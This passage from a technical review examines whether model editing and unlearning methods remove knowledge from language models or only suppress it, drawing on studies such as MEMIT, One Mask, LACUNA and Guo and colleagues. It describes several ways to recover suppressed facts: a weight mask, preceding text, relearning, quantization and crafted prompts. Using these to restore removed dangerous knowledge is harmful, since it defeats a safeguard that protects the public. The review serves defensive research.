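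MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed from ROME, spreads each edit over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J) and handles many facts at once. In each layer it looks for the matrix that minimizes

sum of ‖Wk − m‖² over the old associations + the same sum over the new ones

where k is a subject's coefficient list and m is the output that it should produce. The team does not know the old associations individually, so it estimates their overall effect from a sample of text.

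MEMIT caused much less collateral damage than repeated ROME edits in an experiment that inserted 10,000 true facts into GPT-J and tested the model on those facts and on unrelated ones.

| Model | Edited facts correct | Unrelated facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-J | 26.4% | 27.0% |
| After 10,000 ROME edits, one by one | 21.0% | 0.9% |
| After one MEMIT edit of 10,000 facts | 96.7% | 26.6% |

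MEMIT loses part of this advantage when it edits facts one at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied up to 2,000 successive MEMIT edits to GPT-J and found that its answers about similar subjects grew continuously worse. A developer who removes dangerous facts as they are discovered would face the same problem.

### One mask that reverses many edits

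These scores measure whether the model gives the new answer, but not what happened to the old one. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) examined this in GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model and editing method, they searched for one fixed set of weights in an edited layer that would make the model prefer the original answers again when set to zero. They learned this set, which they called a mask, using 1,000 to 3,000 edits, then applied it to edits of other facts.

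| Editor and model | Weights set to zero in the edited layer | Unseen edits reversed | Top answer matches the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama | 10% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

An edit counts as reversed if the original answer becomes more likely than the new one. Before the team applied the mask, the original answer was more likely for at most 7 percent of edits.

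The mask is the same for every fact, so it cannot contain the old answers. It only sets weights to zero, so it cannot reintroduce the old fact, whereas restoring weights might. The old answers must come from weights that the edit left intact. This makes the study better evidence of suppression than most restoration experiments.

Holmov and colleagues attribute the reversal to what they call overattention. In GPT-2 XL, the layer that ROME edited added about 35 times as much to the answer's score as normal (4.55 instead of 0.13), and later attention layers also added far more. In Llama, the edited layer's contribution rose modestly, and the jump came in attention layers 19 to 21. The later MLPs behaved much as they had before the edit. The mask removed the extra attention contribution. Keeping it on during new ROME edits reduced their success rate from 98 to 38 percent, so most edits seem to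 need the masked weights.

From this they infer that edits take over the attention layers and leave the old fact in place. The claim that the old fact remains is well supported, but the claim about attention is less certain, because they measured how much attention layers added to an answer's score and not where the heads attended. The heads may be copying from the subject's vector as usual, but that vector now holds an unusually strong signal, as in the mountain model with basalt at 3 and granite at 1.

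The results for Llama are also harder to interpret because, before editing, it gave the original answers an average probability of only about 0.00002, compared with 0.045 for GPT-2 XL. Some reversals in Llama may therefore mean only that one unlikely answer became more probable than another. The mask worked less well on ten relations not used to find it, reversing 77 percent of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and 59 percent in Llama.

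Edits can also harm the model as a whole. One sign is higher perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Single ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and the mask brought it down to 25.7. In Llama after MEMIT, however, the mask raised perplexity from 10.8 to 12.5.

### Edits that fail when other text comes first

The old answer can also return without any further change to the weights. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but the old one when other text precedes it. In their tests, this text mentioned the old answer, for instance in a short encyclopedia summary. After editing with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to every plain prompt but returned to the old one in 72.5 percent of cases when the summary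 came first, compared with 55 percent for ROME and 53 percent for MEMIT. When the preceding text was a question that named the old answer, the rate for all three methods fell to between 34 and 39 percent.

Xie and colleagues built their test sets from cases that met their definition of superficial editing, so these percentages do not apply to edits in general. The added text also contains the old answer, so the model may have copied it.

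Their analysis of the model's layers leaves both explanations open. At the subject's last token, the old answer ranked below the new one throughout the early layers, so the added text did not revive the old fact through subject enrichment. Instead, a few late attention heads introduced the old answer at the last position. Switching off the most influential of these heads after a ROME edit lowered the old answer's probability from 57 to 36 percent and raised the new answer's from 16 to 21 percent.

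Xie and colleagues believe that these heads hold the original knowledge. Studies by Geva and colleagues and by Nief and colleagues found that heads in other models store particular facts in their output matrices, which ROME and MEMIT leave unchanged because they edit only MLPs. But a head that copied the answer from the preceding text would produce the same measurements. Xie and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an unlearned Llama-3.2-3B, where removing the most influential directions in such heads cut the probability of the supposedly forgotten answer from 54 to 29 percent.

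### Dangerous facts and ordinary prompting

These experiments all used harmless facts, so we are inferring that the results apply to dangerous ones, although the relearning test on WMDP questions supports that inference. A developer who removes dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning or editing should assume that much of it is still in the weights.

Collateral damage also occurs with WMDP. When Kim and colleagues tested gradient difference on Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the biology questions fell 14.9 points, from 64.7 to 49.8 percent. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell 10.7 points, from 58.9 to 48.2 percent.

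Whether suppression is good enough depends on who can access the weights. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and does not allow fine-tuning, customers can only send prompts. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning methods, argues that suppression may be sufficient in this case as long as the model does not reproduce the knowledge in expected use, and that developers could even prefer it to true removal. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another review, likewise describes suppression as a defence that holds, under standard conditions, against people with no access to the model's internals.

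Some experimental evidence supports this. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) show mathematically that RMU, which pushes a model's vectors towards a random direction, makes the scores of the next tokens more random, so the model gives wrong or meaningless replies. RMU also gives little useful information to automated searches for prompts that draw out the removed knowledge, and RMU models resisted such searches in their tests.

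But expected use is a weak guarantee when the knowledge is dangerous, because the people who most want it will not limit themselves to ordinary questions. Hand-written prompts have recovered knowledge from models treated with RMU. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) compared six methods on three models and describes a choice between forgetting that a changed prompt can undo and forgetting that destroys other abilities. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) found that editing a model can hide a fact from ordinary prompts without making it inaccessible. Suppression therefore makes sense as one safeguard among several on a model that only its developer controls, but it is a poor choice for a model with public weights.

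### Newer removal methods

Most of the evidence for suppression comes from a few older methods: gradient difference, preference optimization, ROME and MEMIT. Holmov and colleagues tested neither AlphaEdit nor editors that train a second network to calculate the weight changes.

The widest comparison of unlearning methods comes from Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. They copied the unlearned model's vectors, one layer at a time, into the original model, which can still read out the facts, and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer dropped. For comparison, they did the same with vectors from a model that never learned the facts. The share erased at a layer is

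drop with the unlearned model's vectors / drop with the never-taught model's vectors

For one question about an invented author's genre, the drops at layer 13 were 0.30 and 1.30, so unlearning had erased 23 percent of what that layer held. The overall score averages these shares across layers, giving more weight to layers that hold more of the fact. A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and 1 means the vectors carry no more of it than those of a never-taught model.

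Lee and colleagues scored 150 unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, made with eight methods. A cutoff score of 0.77 best separated models that had learned the facts from models that had not. The table gives scores for six of the methods, using the version of each that the team judged best by other measures.

| Method | Depth score |
|---|---|
| Training the model to reply "I don't know" | 0.25 |
| Gradient difference | 0.52 |
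| RMU | 0.67 |
| SimNPO, which lowers the probability of the original answers | 0.74 |
| AltPO, which trains the model on plausible alternative answers | 0.82 |
| UNDIAL, which trains the model to imitate its own output with the target answers scored lower | 0.87 |

Some newer methods change the model more deeply than gradient difference does. Despite its high score, UNDIAL reached only 0.10 on a combined measure of forgetting, privacy and general ability. One "I don't know" model scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on everything else, such as names and book titles, so an average can hide large differences between types of fact.

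A high depth score does not prove erasure, because the test, like a probe, measures only the vectors the model computes. Lee and colleagues also ran the test only on facts about TOFU's invented authors, which may be unusually easy to remove.

*TULIP*, Kim and colleagues' method, does better than older methods on WMDP. For each training example, it finds the layer where the answer first becomes readable and trains the model to remove the answer's direction from the vector there. Accuracy on the biology questions fell to 37 percent and MMLU to 52.8 percent. Computer security accuracy fell from 42.7 to 26.7 percent, with almost no loss on MMLU. Kim and colleagues take these results as evidence that the method removes the underlying knowledge, because the questions differ from the documents used for unlearning. But a model that had only stopped retrieving the knowledge would produce the same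 scores. Their robustness tests used reworded questions and lower-precision weights, but not retraining.

Reducing the precision of a model's weights, a common way to reduce the computing resources it needs, can undo unlearning. On TOFU, Kim and colleagues measured how closely the unlearned model's behaviour matched that of a model that had never seen the facts. Scores near 1 mean that a statistical test finds no difference between the two. *TULIP* scored 0.89 at full precision and 0.92 with 8-bit weights, but only 0.30 with 4-bit weights. They suspect that a change along a single direction is too narrow to survive such coarse rounding.

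## Does it help to aim at the layers where facts are looked up?

Ordinary unlearning mostly disturbs the late layers that turn a fact into an answer. A developer could instead allow changes only in the earlier layers that look the fact up. In the model of the two mountains, this would mean changing neuron A and leaving the shared head alone. The developer first has to work out which parts of the model to change, a step called localization. Researchers disagree about whether localization improves unlearning.

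### Two ways of choosing layers

The older way is to use causal tracing, the noise-and-restore test that Choe and colleagues used to compare GPT, Llama and Qwen models, to find which components change the output. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "The Space Needle is in the city of", which a model should complete with "Seattle". Adding noise to the subject's tokens lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the clean output of one component at a time.

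A component's score is the share of the lost probability that returns:

tracing effect = (restored − noised) / (clean − noised)

If restoring one layer brought "Seattle" back to 0.462, that layer's effect would be 0.461 / 0.922 = 0.5.

Causal tracing needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the difference between each component's clean and noised outputs by a gradient, which measures how quickly the answer's score changes as that output changes. The estimate is fast but approximate, because it assumes the score keeps changing at the same rate over the whole difference.

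The other way is to find where the subject's attributes first appear, whether or not those layers have a large effect on the output. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, did this for Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. Their first set of facts linked each of 1,567 athletes with baseball, basketball or football. They trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the residual stream after each layer. Accuracy rose sharply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma 7B and layers 2 to 8 of the other two models, so they treated the MLPs in those layers as the lookup layers.

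The answers in CounterFact, the second set, are too varied to sort into a few categories, so Guo and colleagues could not use probes. They instead used path patching, which corrupts what one component sends to another along a single route and leaves the other routes alone. They first looked for heads and MLPs that directly changed the gap between the scores of the right answer and a wrong one, and treated these as the extraction parts. They then looked for MLPs that changed the gap through the extraction parts, and kept those with an effect above 0.02.

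### Why output tracing tends to select extraction parts

Many facts pass through the same extraction components, while the lookup of each fact is spread over several layers. Suppose four early MLPs store the granite fact. Each adds 0.25 to the granite number at Mountain A, and the head copies the total of 1 to the last position. Four other MLPs do the same for Mountain B and basalt. After the experimenter adds noise to the subject, the MLPs no longer respond to the mountain, so the head copies 0. The table shows how much of the head's normal output returns when the experimenter restores one component at a time.

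| Restored component | Mountain A | Mountain B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction head | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any one of MLPs 1–4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Any one of MLPs 5–8 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

A developer who trained only the highest-scoring component would train the head, which does not store the rock types. Path patching avoids this mistake because the experimenter excludes the head before comparing the MLPs.

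Guo and colleagues found this pattern in real models. For an edit of 16 CounterFact facts, they measured how much of each mechanism the tracing methods selected.

| Method | Extraction heads | Extraction MLPs | Lookup MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 50% | 60% | 9% |
| Causal tracing | 30% | 30% | 36% |

Attribution patching clearly favoured extraction over lookup. Causal tracing was less skewed towards extraction, and in Gemma 2 9B it picked out some of the early lookup layers. The noise-and-restore tests on GPT-2 XL that led to the ROME editing method also pointed to fairly early MLPs.

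Causal tracing results seem to depend on which components and token positions the experimenter compares. In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that accepts images, after it had been fine-tuned on personal details of a set of people. The MLP effects were largest at the name tokens in layers 0 to 5 when a question named the person, and at the image tokens in layers 7 to 12 when a picture showed the person. Attention mattered most at the last token, in middle to late layers.

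Ko and colleagues then checked whether the MLPs stored the details or only passed them on. They copied the fine-tuned weights of one type of component into the original model, which did not know these people. MLP weights alone produced about 80 percent of the gain from copying both types, and attention weights alone produced 58 percent. Layers 8 to 15 added the most, and they overlap with the tracing result for pictures. So causal tracing can find layers that store facts, at least when it is applied to MLPs and to the subject's own tokens.

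### Training only the lookup layers

To find out whether the choice of layers matters, Guo and colleagues gave each model the same training and changed only which weights it could update. The localized sets all had the same number of weights. For comparison, they also trained all weights, all MLPs, and random selections of components. The loss was

loss = λ₁ × (loss on the new answers) + λ₂ × (loss on the facts to keep) + λ₃ × (loss on ordinary text)

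where λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set the weight of each part. In the main sports task, the new answer for each of 16 or 64 athletes was one of the two wrong sports. In other tasks, they moved every athlete in one sport to golf, edited 16 or 64 CounterFact facts, or removed a sport without supplying a new answer.

The models did about equally well in the format used for training, whichever weights had changed. They differed when Guo and colleagues switched to multiple choice. After the edits to single athletes, the models trained in the lookup layers chose the new sport more often than the others, by a margin of more than 40 percent. The table gives each model's accuracy on the task of removing all basketball players. Lower numbers are better in the two columns about basketball.

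| Weights trained | Basketball, original format | Other sports | Basketball, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| All weights | 0.0% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 99.4% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 61.2% |

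After training on the parts that attribution patching selected, the model never named basketball in the original format but still picked it 77 percent of the time in multiple choice. This would be expected if training had broken one way of reading out the fact but left the fact in place. Side effects hardly differ, with all MMLU scores within two points of one another. On CounterFact, editing the lookup layers caused slightly fewer wrong answers about similar subjects.

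The table also shows that training the whole model did fairly well. Lookup targeting beat it by about 9 points on multiple choice, but beat causal tracing by 74. The effect in this study therefore comes more from causal tracing being a poor choice than from lookup targeting being an especially good one. A model can also pass the basketball test by learning to avoid the word "basketball", without forgetting anything about individual athletes.

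The probes gave similar results. Guo and colleagues trained them on athletes whose sport they had not edited, then applied them to the edited ones. After edits guided by output tracing, the probes still identified the original sport in the early layers with almost 100 percent accuracy. After edits to the lookup layers, they identified the original sport least often and the new one earliest. In Gemma 2 9B, though, training all weights, all MLPs or random MLPs did about as well.

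To test relearning, the team retrained each edited model on the correct sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited at the components chosen by causal tracing recovered up to 63 percent of the lost answers, compared with about 20 percent after lookup targeting. With three sports, a guess is right about a third of the time, so part of the 63 percent could be luck. The 20 percent is below the guessing rate, probably because the model still gave the wrong sports it had learned during editing. Editing all weights, all MLPs or random components again gave results close to those of lookup targeting.

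They also optimized a short string of input vectors on half the edited facts and tested whether it brought back the other half. This recovered little except in Gemma 2 9B, where accuracy on the original sports passed 60 percent after output tracing but stayed under 40 percent after lookup targeting.

The relearning test distinguished the methods only for edits to individual athletes. When an edit had reassigned every athlete in one sport to golf, retraining on half of them restored the other half completely in all models, because the models could infer the rule. On CounterFact, no model regained more than 7 percent of the lost answers, whichever weights the edit had changed.

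The study has other limits. Its answers were an unusually tidy set of three sports, and finding the lookup layers required manual analysis of each model. Guo and colleagues also found attention heads after layer 2 that affected how the models represented an athlete's sport, but left them out of the lookup set based on earlier research. They tuned the learning rate for only three of the choices of weights and reused those settings for the rest, although the best rate depended strongly on the choice. This may partly explain why attribution patching and random components did worse.

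The team offers more evidence that output tracing leads training to the extraction parts. They let training choose about 6 million weights to set to zero. With causal tracing, it chose 0.15 percent of the weights in the extraction MLPs, 0.13 percent in the lookup MLPs and 0.11 percent in the extraction heads. The gap between the two groups of MLPs is very small, and the extraction heads had a lower share than either. The multiple-choice and probe results support the team's explanation better than these counts do.

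### Editing a layer that does not hold the fact

Hase and colleagues had already reported that causal tracing is no guide to where an edit will work. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and traced each one, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. For many facts, the effect peaked outside the early-to-middle layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn, and measured

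rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. The score is 1 if the edited model is certain of the new answer and 0 if the edit did nothing.

If editing works best where a fact is stored, facts with a large tracing effect at a layer should have high rewrite scores when that layer is edited. At layer 6, the standard choice for ROME, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

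Localization also helped little when Hase and colleagues tested removing a fact, rather than replacing it, by minimizing the probability of the correct answer. They tried three other goals: reinforcing the correct answer, restoring the output that the noised prompt produced, and training the model to give the correct answer to a noised prompt. They used four editing methods for each goal. Tracing effects explained at most 3.2 percent more of the variation in editing success than the choice of layer did. That maximum came from training the model to answer noised prompts correctly, the task most similar to causal tracing. The result held for GPT-2 XL and for a second dataset.

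Their explanation is that an edit to one layer can override what other layers supply. In the mountain model, a developer can leave neuron A unchanged and make a later layer add (0, 0, −1, 1) for Mountain A. Adding this to neuron A's (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0, 0, 0, 1), and the model answers "basalt". ROME reached average rewrite scores above 96 percent at every layer they tested except the last, so editing almost any layer can work.

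The edits that Holmov and colleagues reversed show that a high rewrite score does not mean the old answer is gone. Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing identifies where a model carries a fact during processing, which is a different question from where a developer can most easily change the answer.

### Unlearning with the location known in advance

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about unlearning in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, using Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and the TOFU dataset of invented authors. They first tried three published localization methods. One scores each MLP value vector by how strongly the facts activate it. Another, MemFlex, compares gradients for the facts to forget and the facts to keep. The last, WAGLE, estimates how much each weight contributes to forgetting and subtracts the expected harm to other knowledge. For each method,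 they unlearned by changing only the top-ranked 10 percent of value vectors, and compared the result with changing a random 10 percent.

Their main score measures the trade-off between forgetting and keeping. For each answer, they found how much of it the model had to be given before it could complete the rest correctly. If a few words are enough, the model has retained the answer well. They then blended the original and unlearned weights in different proportions, plotted forgetting against retention, and took the area under the curve, where a larger area is better.

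Random selection scored 0.529 on Llama, while the three localization methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525. On OLMo, random selection scored 0.582 and the localization methods scored between 0.508 and 0.542. In two follow-up experiments, WAGLE beat random selection by 0.005 but did worse on the other measure, which compares forgetting after each model has lost 5 percent of its general ability.

Poor localization could explain these results, so the team ran a second experiment in which they knew where the information was stored. They trained a model on the authors to keep, picked 10 percent of the value vectors at random, and taught the model the remaining authors by changing only those vectors. They then unlearned these authors in two ways, changing either those same vectors or a different 10 percent. The table gives the area scores, averaged over five runs.

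| Unlearning objective | Llama, right vectors | Llama, wrong vectors | OLMo, right vectors | OLMo, wrong vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| Direct preference optimization | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

None of the differences was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). When the team trained each layer's MLP output directly to match that of the model that had never learned the facts, changing the wrong vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the right ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that no particular set of weights has to change for unlearning to work.

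That conclusion holds only for unlearning as Lee and colleagues' scores measure it. When they changed the wrong vectors, the vectors that held the authors' details stayed exactly as training had left them, so the facts were still in the weights and, by Deeb and Roger's definition, had not been removed. The experiment shows quite convincingly that a model can stop reproducing a fact, with little extra damage, while the fact remains. It can't show whether changing the right vectors makes the loss more durable, because they ran no relearning test.

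It also doesn't compare lookup layers with extraction layers. Both the right and the wrong vectors were chosen at random from the whole model, so each set included vectors from early and late layers.

### LACUNA

To check a localization method, you need to know where a fact is actually stored. Comparing the method with a second one would only show whether the two agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by planting facts in weights they choose beforehand, as Lee and colleagues did, but in much larger training runs and at the level of single weights.

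The facts were the personal details of 1,200 invented people. Boglioni and colleagues divided them into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5 percent of the weights, leaving out a few parts such as the last two layers. They then continued pretraining two open models, OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. Ordinary text could change any weight, but text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. Three groups supplied the facts to forget and three the facts to keep. With less than 5 percent per group, the models did not memorize the details reliably.

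The tests covered email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers. For each kind of detail, the team chose 100 people whose detail the model had to forget and 100 people for whom it had to keep a different kind of detail.

LACUNA's precision score is the probability that unlearning changed a randomly chosen planted weight more than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. Suppose two planted weights change by 0.9 and 0.4, and three other weights change by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The planted weight changes more in five of the six possible pairs, so the score is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score of 0.5 means that the method targeted planted weights no better than chance. Boglioni and colleagues measured change in several ways, including whether a weight moved back towards its value before planting, and reported each unlearning method's best score.

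They tested SimNPO, which can change weights throughout the model, and MemFlex and the editing method AlphaEdit, which first choose where to make changes. They compared these with an oracle that applied plain gradient difference only to the weights that held the facts to forget. The table gives the results for email addresses. "Reproduced" is the share of tokens the model still got right in the addresses it was supposed to forget.

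| Method | Precision (1B) | Reproduced (1B) | Reproduced (7B) | Change in MMLU (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 37.1% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 1.6% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 9.8% | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 1.6% | −1.5 |

SimNPO, the best ordinary method, did barely better than chance, scoring between 0.512 and 0.516 for all four kinds of detail and both models. The oracle was told which weights to change, so its high score is expected, but that score confirms that the measure can detect precise unlearning.

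In the 7B results, MemFlex forgot the addresses as well as the oracle did and lowered MMLU scores by the same amount, yet its precision was exactly at chance, which shows how little a model's answers reveal. To measure how much remained, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on details of other invented people, then counted how many of the 100 forgotten people's details appeared at least once in 200 attempts. For email addresses, they describe MemFlex and AlphaEdit as highly susceptible to this fine-tuning. SimNPO leaked fewer addresses, and the oracle leaked the fewest.

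The oracle was not the best method on every measure. It leaked about as much as SimNPO on phone and licence numbers, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers from the 7B model. The oracle was also worse than SimNPO at making the 7B model forget phone numbers in the first place, with 11 percent of tokens still correct compared with 1.1 percent. In the 7B model, SimNPO and the oracle mostly leaked the same people's addresses, so a few facts may be hard to remove by any method, though the evidence is only a small number of leaks.

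The results are harder to interpret because the planted weights were scattered at random and no method in the comparison was built to find facts stored that way. AlphaEdit, for example, changed only layers 4 to 8. Ordinary training may well scatter facts less, in which case these scores would understate the precision of methods that choose whole layers or modules. However, when Boglioni and colleagues recalculated the precision of MemFlex and AlphaEdit within only the parts each could change, it did not improve.

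The comparison also lacks the control that Lee and colleagues used. The oracle differs from SimNPO both in its training objective and in changing far fewer weights. Testing gradient difference on the same number of wrong weights would have shown how much of the oracle's advantage came from location. Without that test, LACUNA gives good evidence that current methods miss the right weights, but weaker evidence that changing the right weights is what stops the leaks.

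### Is location irrelevant, or do the methods miss it?

Whether location matters seems to depend on the goal. It matters very little for changing what a model says. Hase and colleagues could insert a new answer at almost any layer, and Lee and colleagues could suppress a fact just as well by editing weights that did not store it. Poor localization cannot explain the second result, because the team had chosen where the fact was stored.

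Location matters if the goal is to remove a fact from the weights, because a method that never changes the weights holding the fact leaves it there, however well the model behaves afterwards. The null results don't contradict this, since neither study tested whether the facts could come back. The two studies that did, by Guo and colleagues and by Boglioni and colleagues, both found some advantage in changing the right parts.

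*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) adds a different kind of support, reporting that resistance to relearning depends on which weights unlearning moves as well as how far it moves them. It introduces a score for how much a change concentrates on weights that matter for the facts to forget while sparing those that matter for other knowledge. The score predicts resistance to relearning without any retraining. The tests included WMDP's computer security questions, so this is one of the few results here that concern a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. However, the score is much better at separating methods that change a few weights from methods that change nearly all of them than at ranking the methods that change nearly all of them.

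Some evidence goes against aiming at early layers. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) describes an unlearning method that selects a small set of layers to change, and tests different selections in Llama 3.2 1B. On two measures of forgetting where lower is better, changing only the first four or so layers gave scores of 4.80 and 4.70. Changing eight layers, mostly in the middle and late parts of the model, gave 1.30 and 1.32. Changing the early layers also did more damage to general ability.

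This may be because an answer is easy to change from late in the model, which is also where Hong and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning has most of its effect. A fixed block at the start of a small model is also a crude version of lookup targeting. Guo and colleagues chose layers by measurement, and in their models the lookup layers ran from layer 2 to layer 7 or 8. Still, a developer should not assume that choosing early layers is good enough.

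Even with better measurement, one set of layers may not suit every fact, because different facts depend on different layers. Kim and colleagues point out that RMU works at a single layer for the whole forget set, as does LUNAR, which pushes the model's vectors towards those that produce refusals. When Llama 3.1 8B was made to forget 5 percent of TOFU's authors, RMU scored 0.14 and LUNAR 0.54 for similarity to a model that had never seen those authors. Kim and colleagues' method, which chooses a layer for each token of an answer, scored 0.89. In the 3B version of Llama, RMU nearly matched their method, scoring 0.39 against 0.42. Their method does not target lookup as such, but its training can change any layer up to the chosen one, including those that look the fact up.

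The cleanest evidence for targeting lookup layers comes from facts about which of three sports an athlete plays. Answers to questions about dangerous knowledge in biology or computer security do not fall into a few categories, so a developer could not find the lookup layers with the same simple probes. Path patching would be the natural substitute. Guo and colleagues used it on CounterFact, where their edits held up better on multiple-choice questions, but the relearning test was inconclusive about whether the edits had removed the original facts more thoroughly.

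## Can removal separate dangerous content from harmless content stored in the same layers?

Even if a developer edits only the lookup layers, the edit changes weights that also hold many other facts. A typical input activates hundreds or thousands of neurons in a single MLP, so a dangerous fact and a harmless one can share many of the weights that produce them. To remove only the dangerous fact, the developer needs to change those shared weights in a way that affects the model's response to the dangerous input but not to the harmless one.

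This difficulty doesn't arise in the model of the two mountains, because each mountain has its own neuron. It arises once Mountain B also activates neuron A. In research on model editing, a subject's key is the list of coefficients that the subject produces in a layer, which is different from the key of a single neuron. Suppose Mountain A's key is (1, 0), so it activates only neuron A, and Mountain B's key is (0.6, 0.8), so it activates both neurons. Suppose also that both mountains are made of granite. Neuron A's value supplies 1 unit of granite and neuron B's value supplies 0.5, so Mountain B gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1 unit.

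If the developer sets neuron A's value to zero, the granite signal disappears for Mountain A but also falls to 0.4 units for Mountain B. The model names a rock only when its signal is above 0.5, so it can no longer answer for Mountain B either. The developer can avoid this by raising neuron B's value at the same time.

| Edit | Neuron A's granite | Neuron B's granite | Mountain A gets | Mountain B gets |
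|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete along Mountain A's own key | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Delete along the part of that key not shared with B | 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 1 |

### The algebra of overlap

The same calculation works for any two facts in a layer. Let W be the MLP's second weight matrix, which turns keys into outputs. For key A it returns the value a, and for key B the value b:

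W·kA = a and W·kB = b

Both keys have length 1, and c is their cosine, which is 0 when they have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. The simplest deletion subtracts a along A's own key:

W′ = W − a·kAᵀ

Then W′·kA = a − a = 0, so fact A is gone, but W′·kB = b − c·a, so B's output has also changed.

To protect B, the developer first takes the part of A's key that is at right angles to B's key, q = kA − c·kB, whose squared length is 1 − c². The deletion becomes

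W″ = W − a·qᵀ / (1 − c²)

The product of q with kA is 1 − c², so W″·kA = 0. The product of q with kB is 0, so W″·kB is still b. This edit is larger than the simple deletion by a factor of 1 / √(1 − c²).

| Cosine c | Shift in B's output after the simple deletion | Size of the protective deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.3a | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | −0.6a | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | −0.95a | 3.2 |

A larger edit can disturb facts that the developer did not think to protect. In the mountain example, a third mountain with the key (0, 1) would have received 0.5 units of granite, too little for the model to answer "granite". After the protective deletion it gets 1.25, and the model wrongly calls it granite. The developer could protect that mountain too, but each protected key leaves fewer directions for the deletion to use. If A's key is a mixture of the protected keys, no usable direction remains.

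### How much real facts overlap

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the general form of this result for ROME edits. An edit to one fact shifts the output for any other fact by

shift = p × (new output for the edited fact − its old output)

where p measures the overlap between the two keys, after a correction for which coefficients tend to be active together. Without that correction, and with keys of length 1, p is the cosine c. After many edits the shifts add up.

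The overlap p was measured for every pair among 128 CounterFact subjects, in all layers of 11 models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. Most pairs had an overlap close to zero, but no layer had zero overlap for every pair. Larger models had less overlap than smaller ones of the same family. Early layers had less than late ones, which modestly supports editing where the model looks facts up. Small overlaps do little harm in a single edit, but their combined effect could explain why GPT-J lost almost all its unrelated facts after 10,000 successive ROME edits.

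A few pairs of subjects overlapped almost completely. In the first layer, the writers Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky had an overlap above 0.95 in all four models compared, and 1.00 in GPT-J. An edit there cannot separate them, so changing Mayakovsky's native language to French also changes Bukovsky's. Hu and colleagues suggest that such pairs are closely related in meaning, but "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also scored 1.00 in GPT-J's first layer. More likely, the overlap is high because both names in each pair end in the same characters, and the first layer has had little chance to gather information from earlier tokens that would distinguish them.

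### Protecting many facts at once

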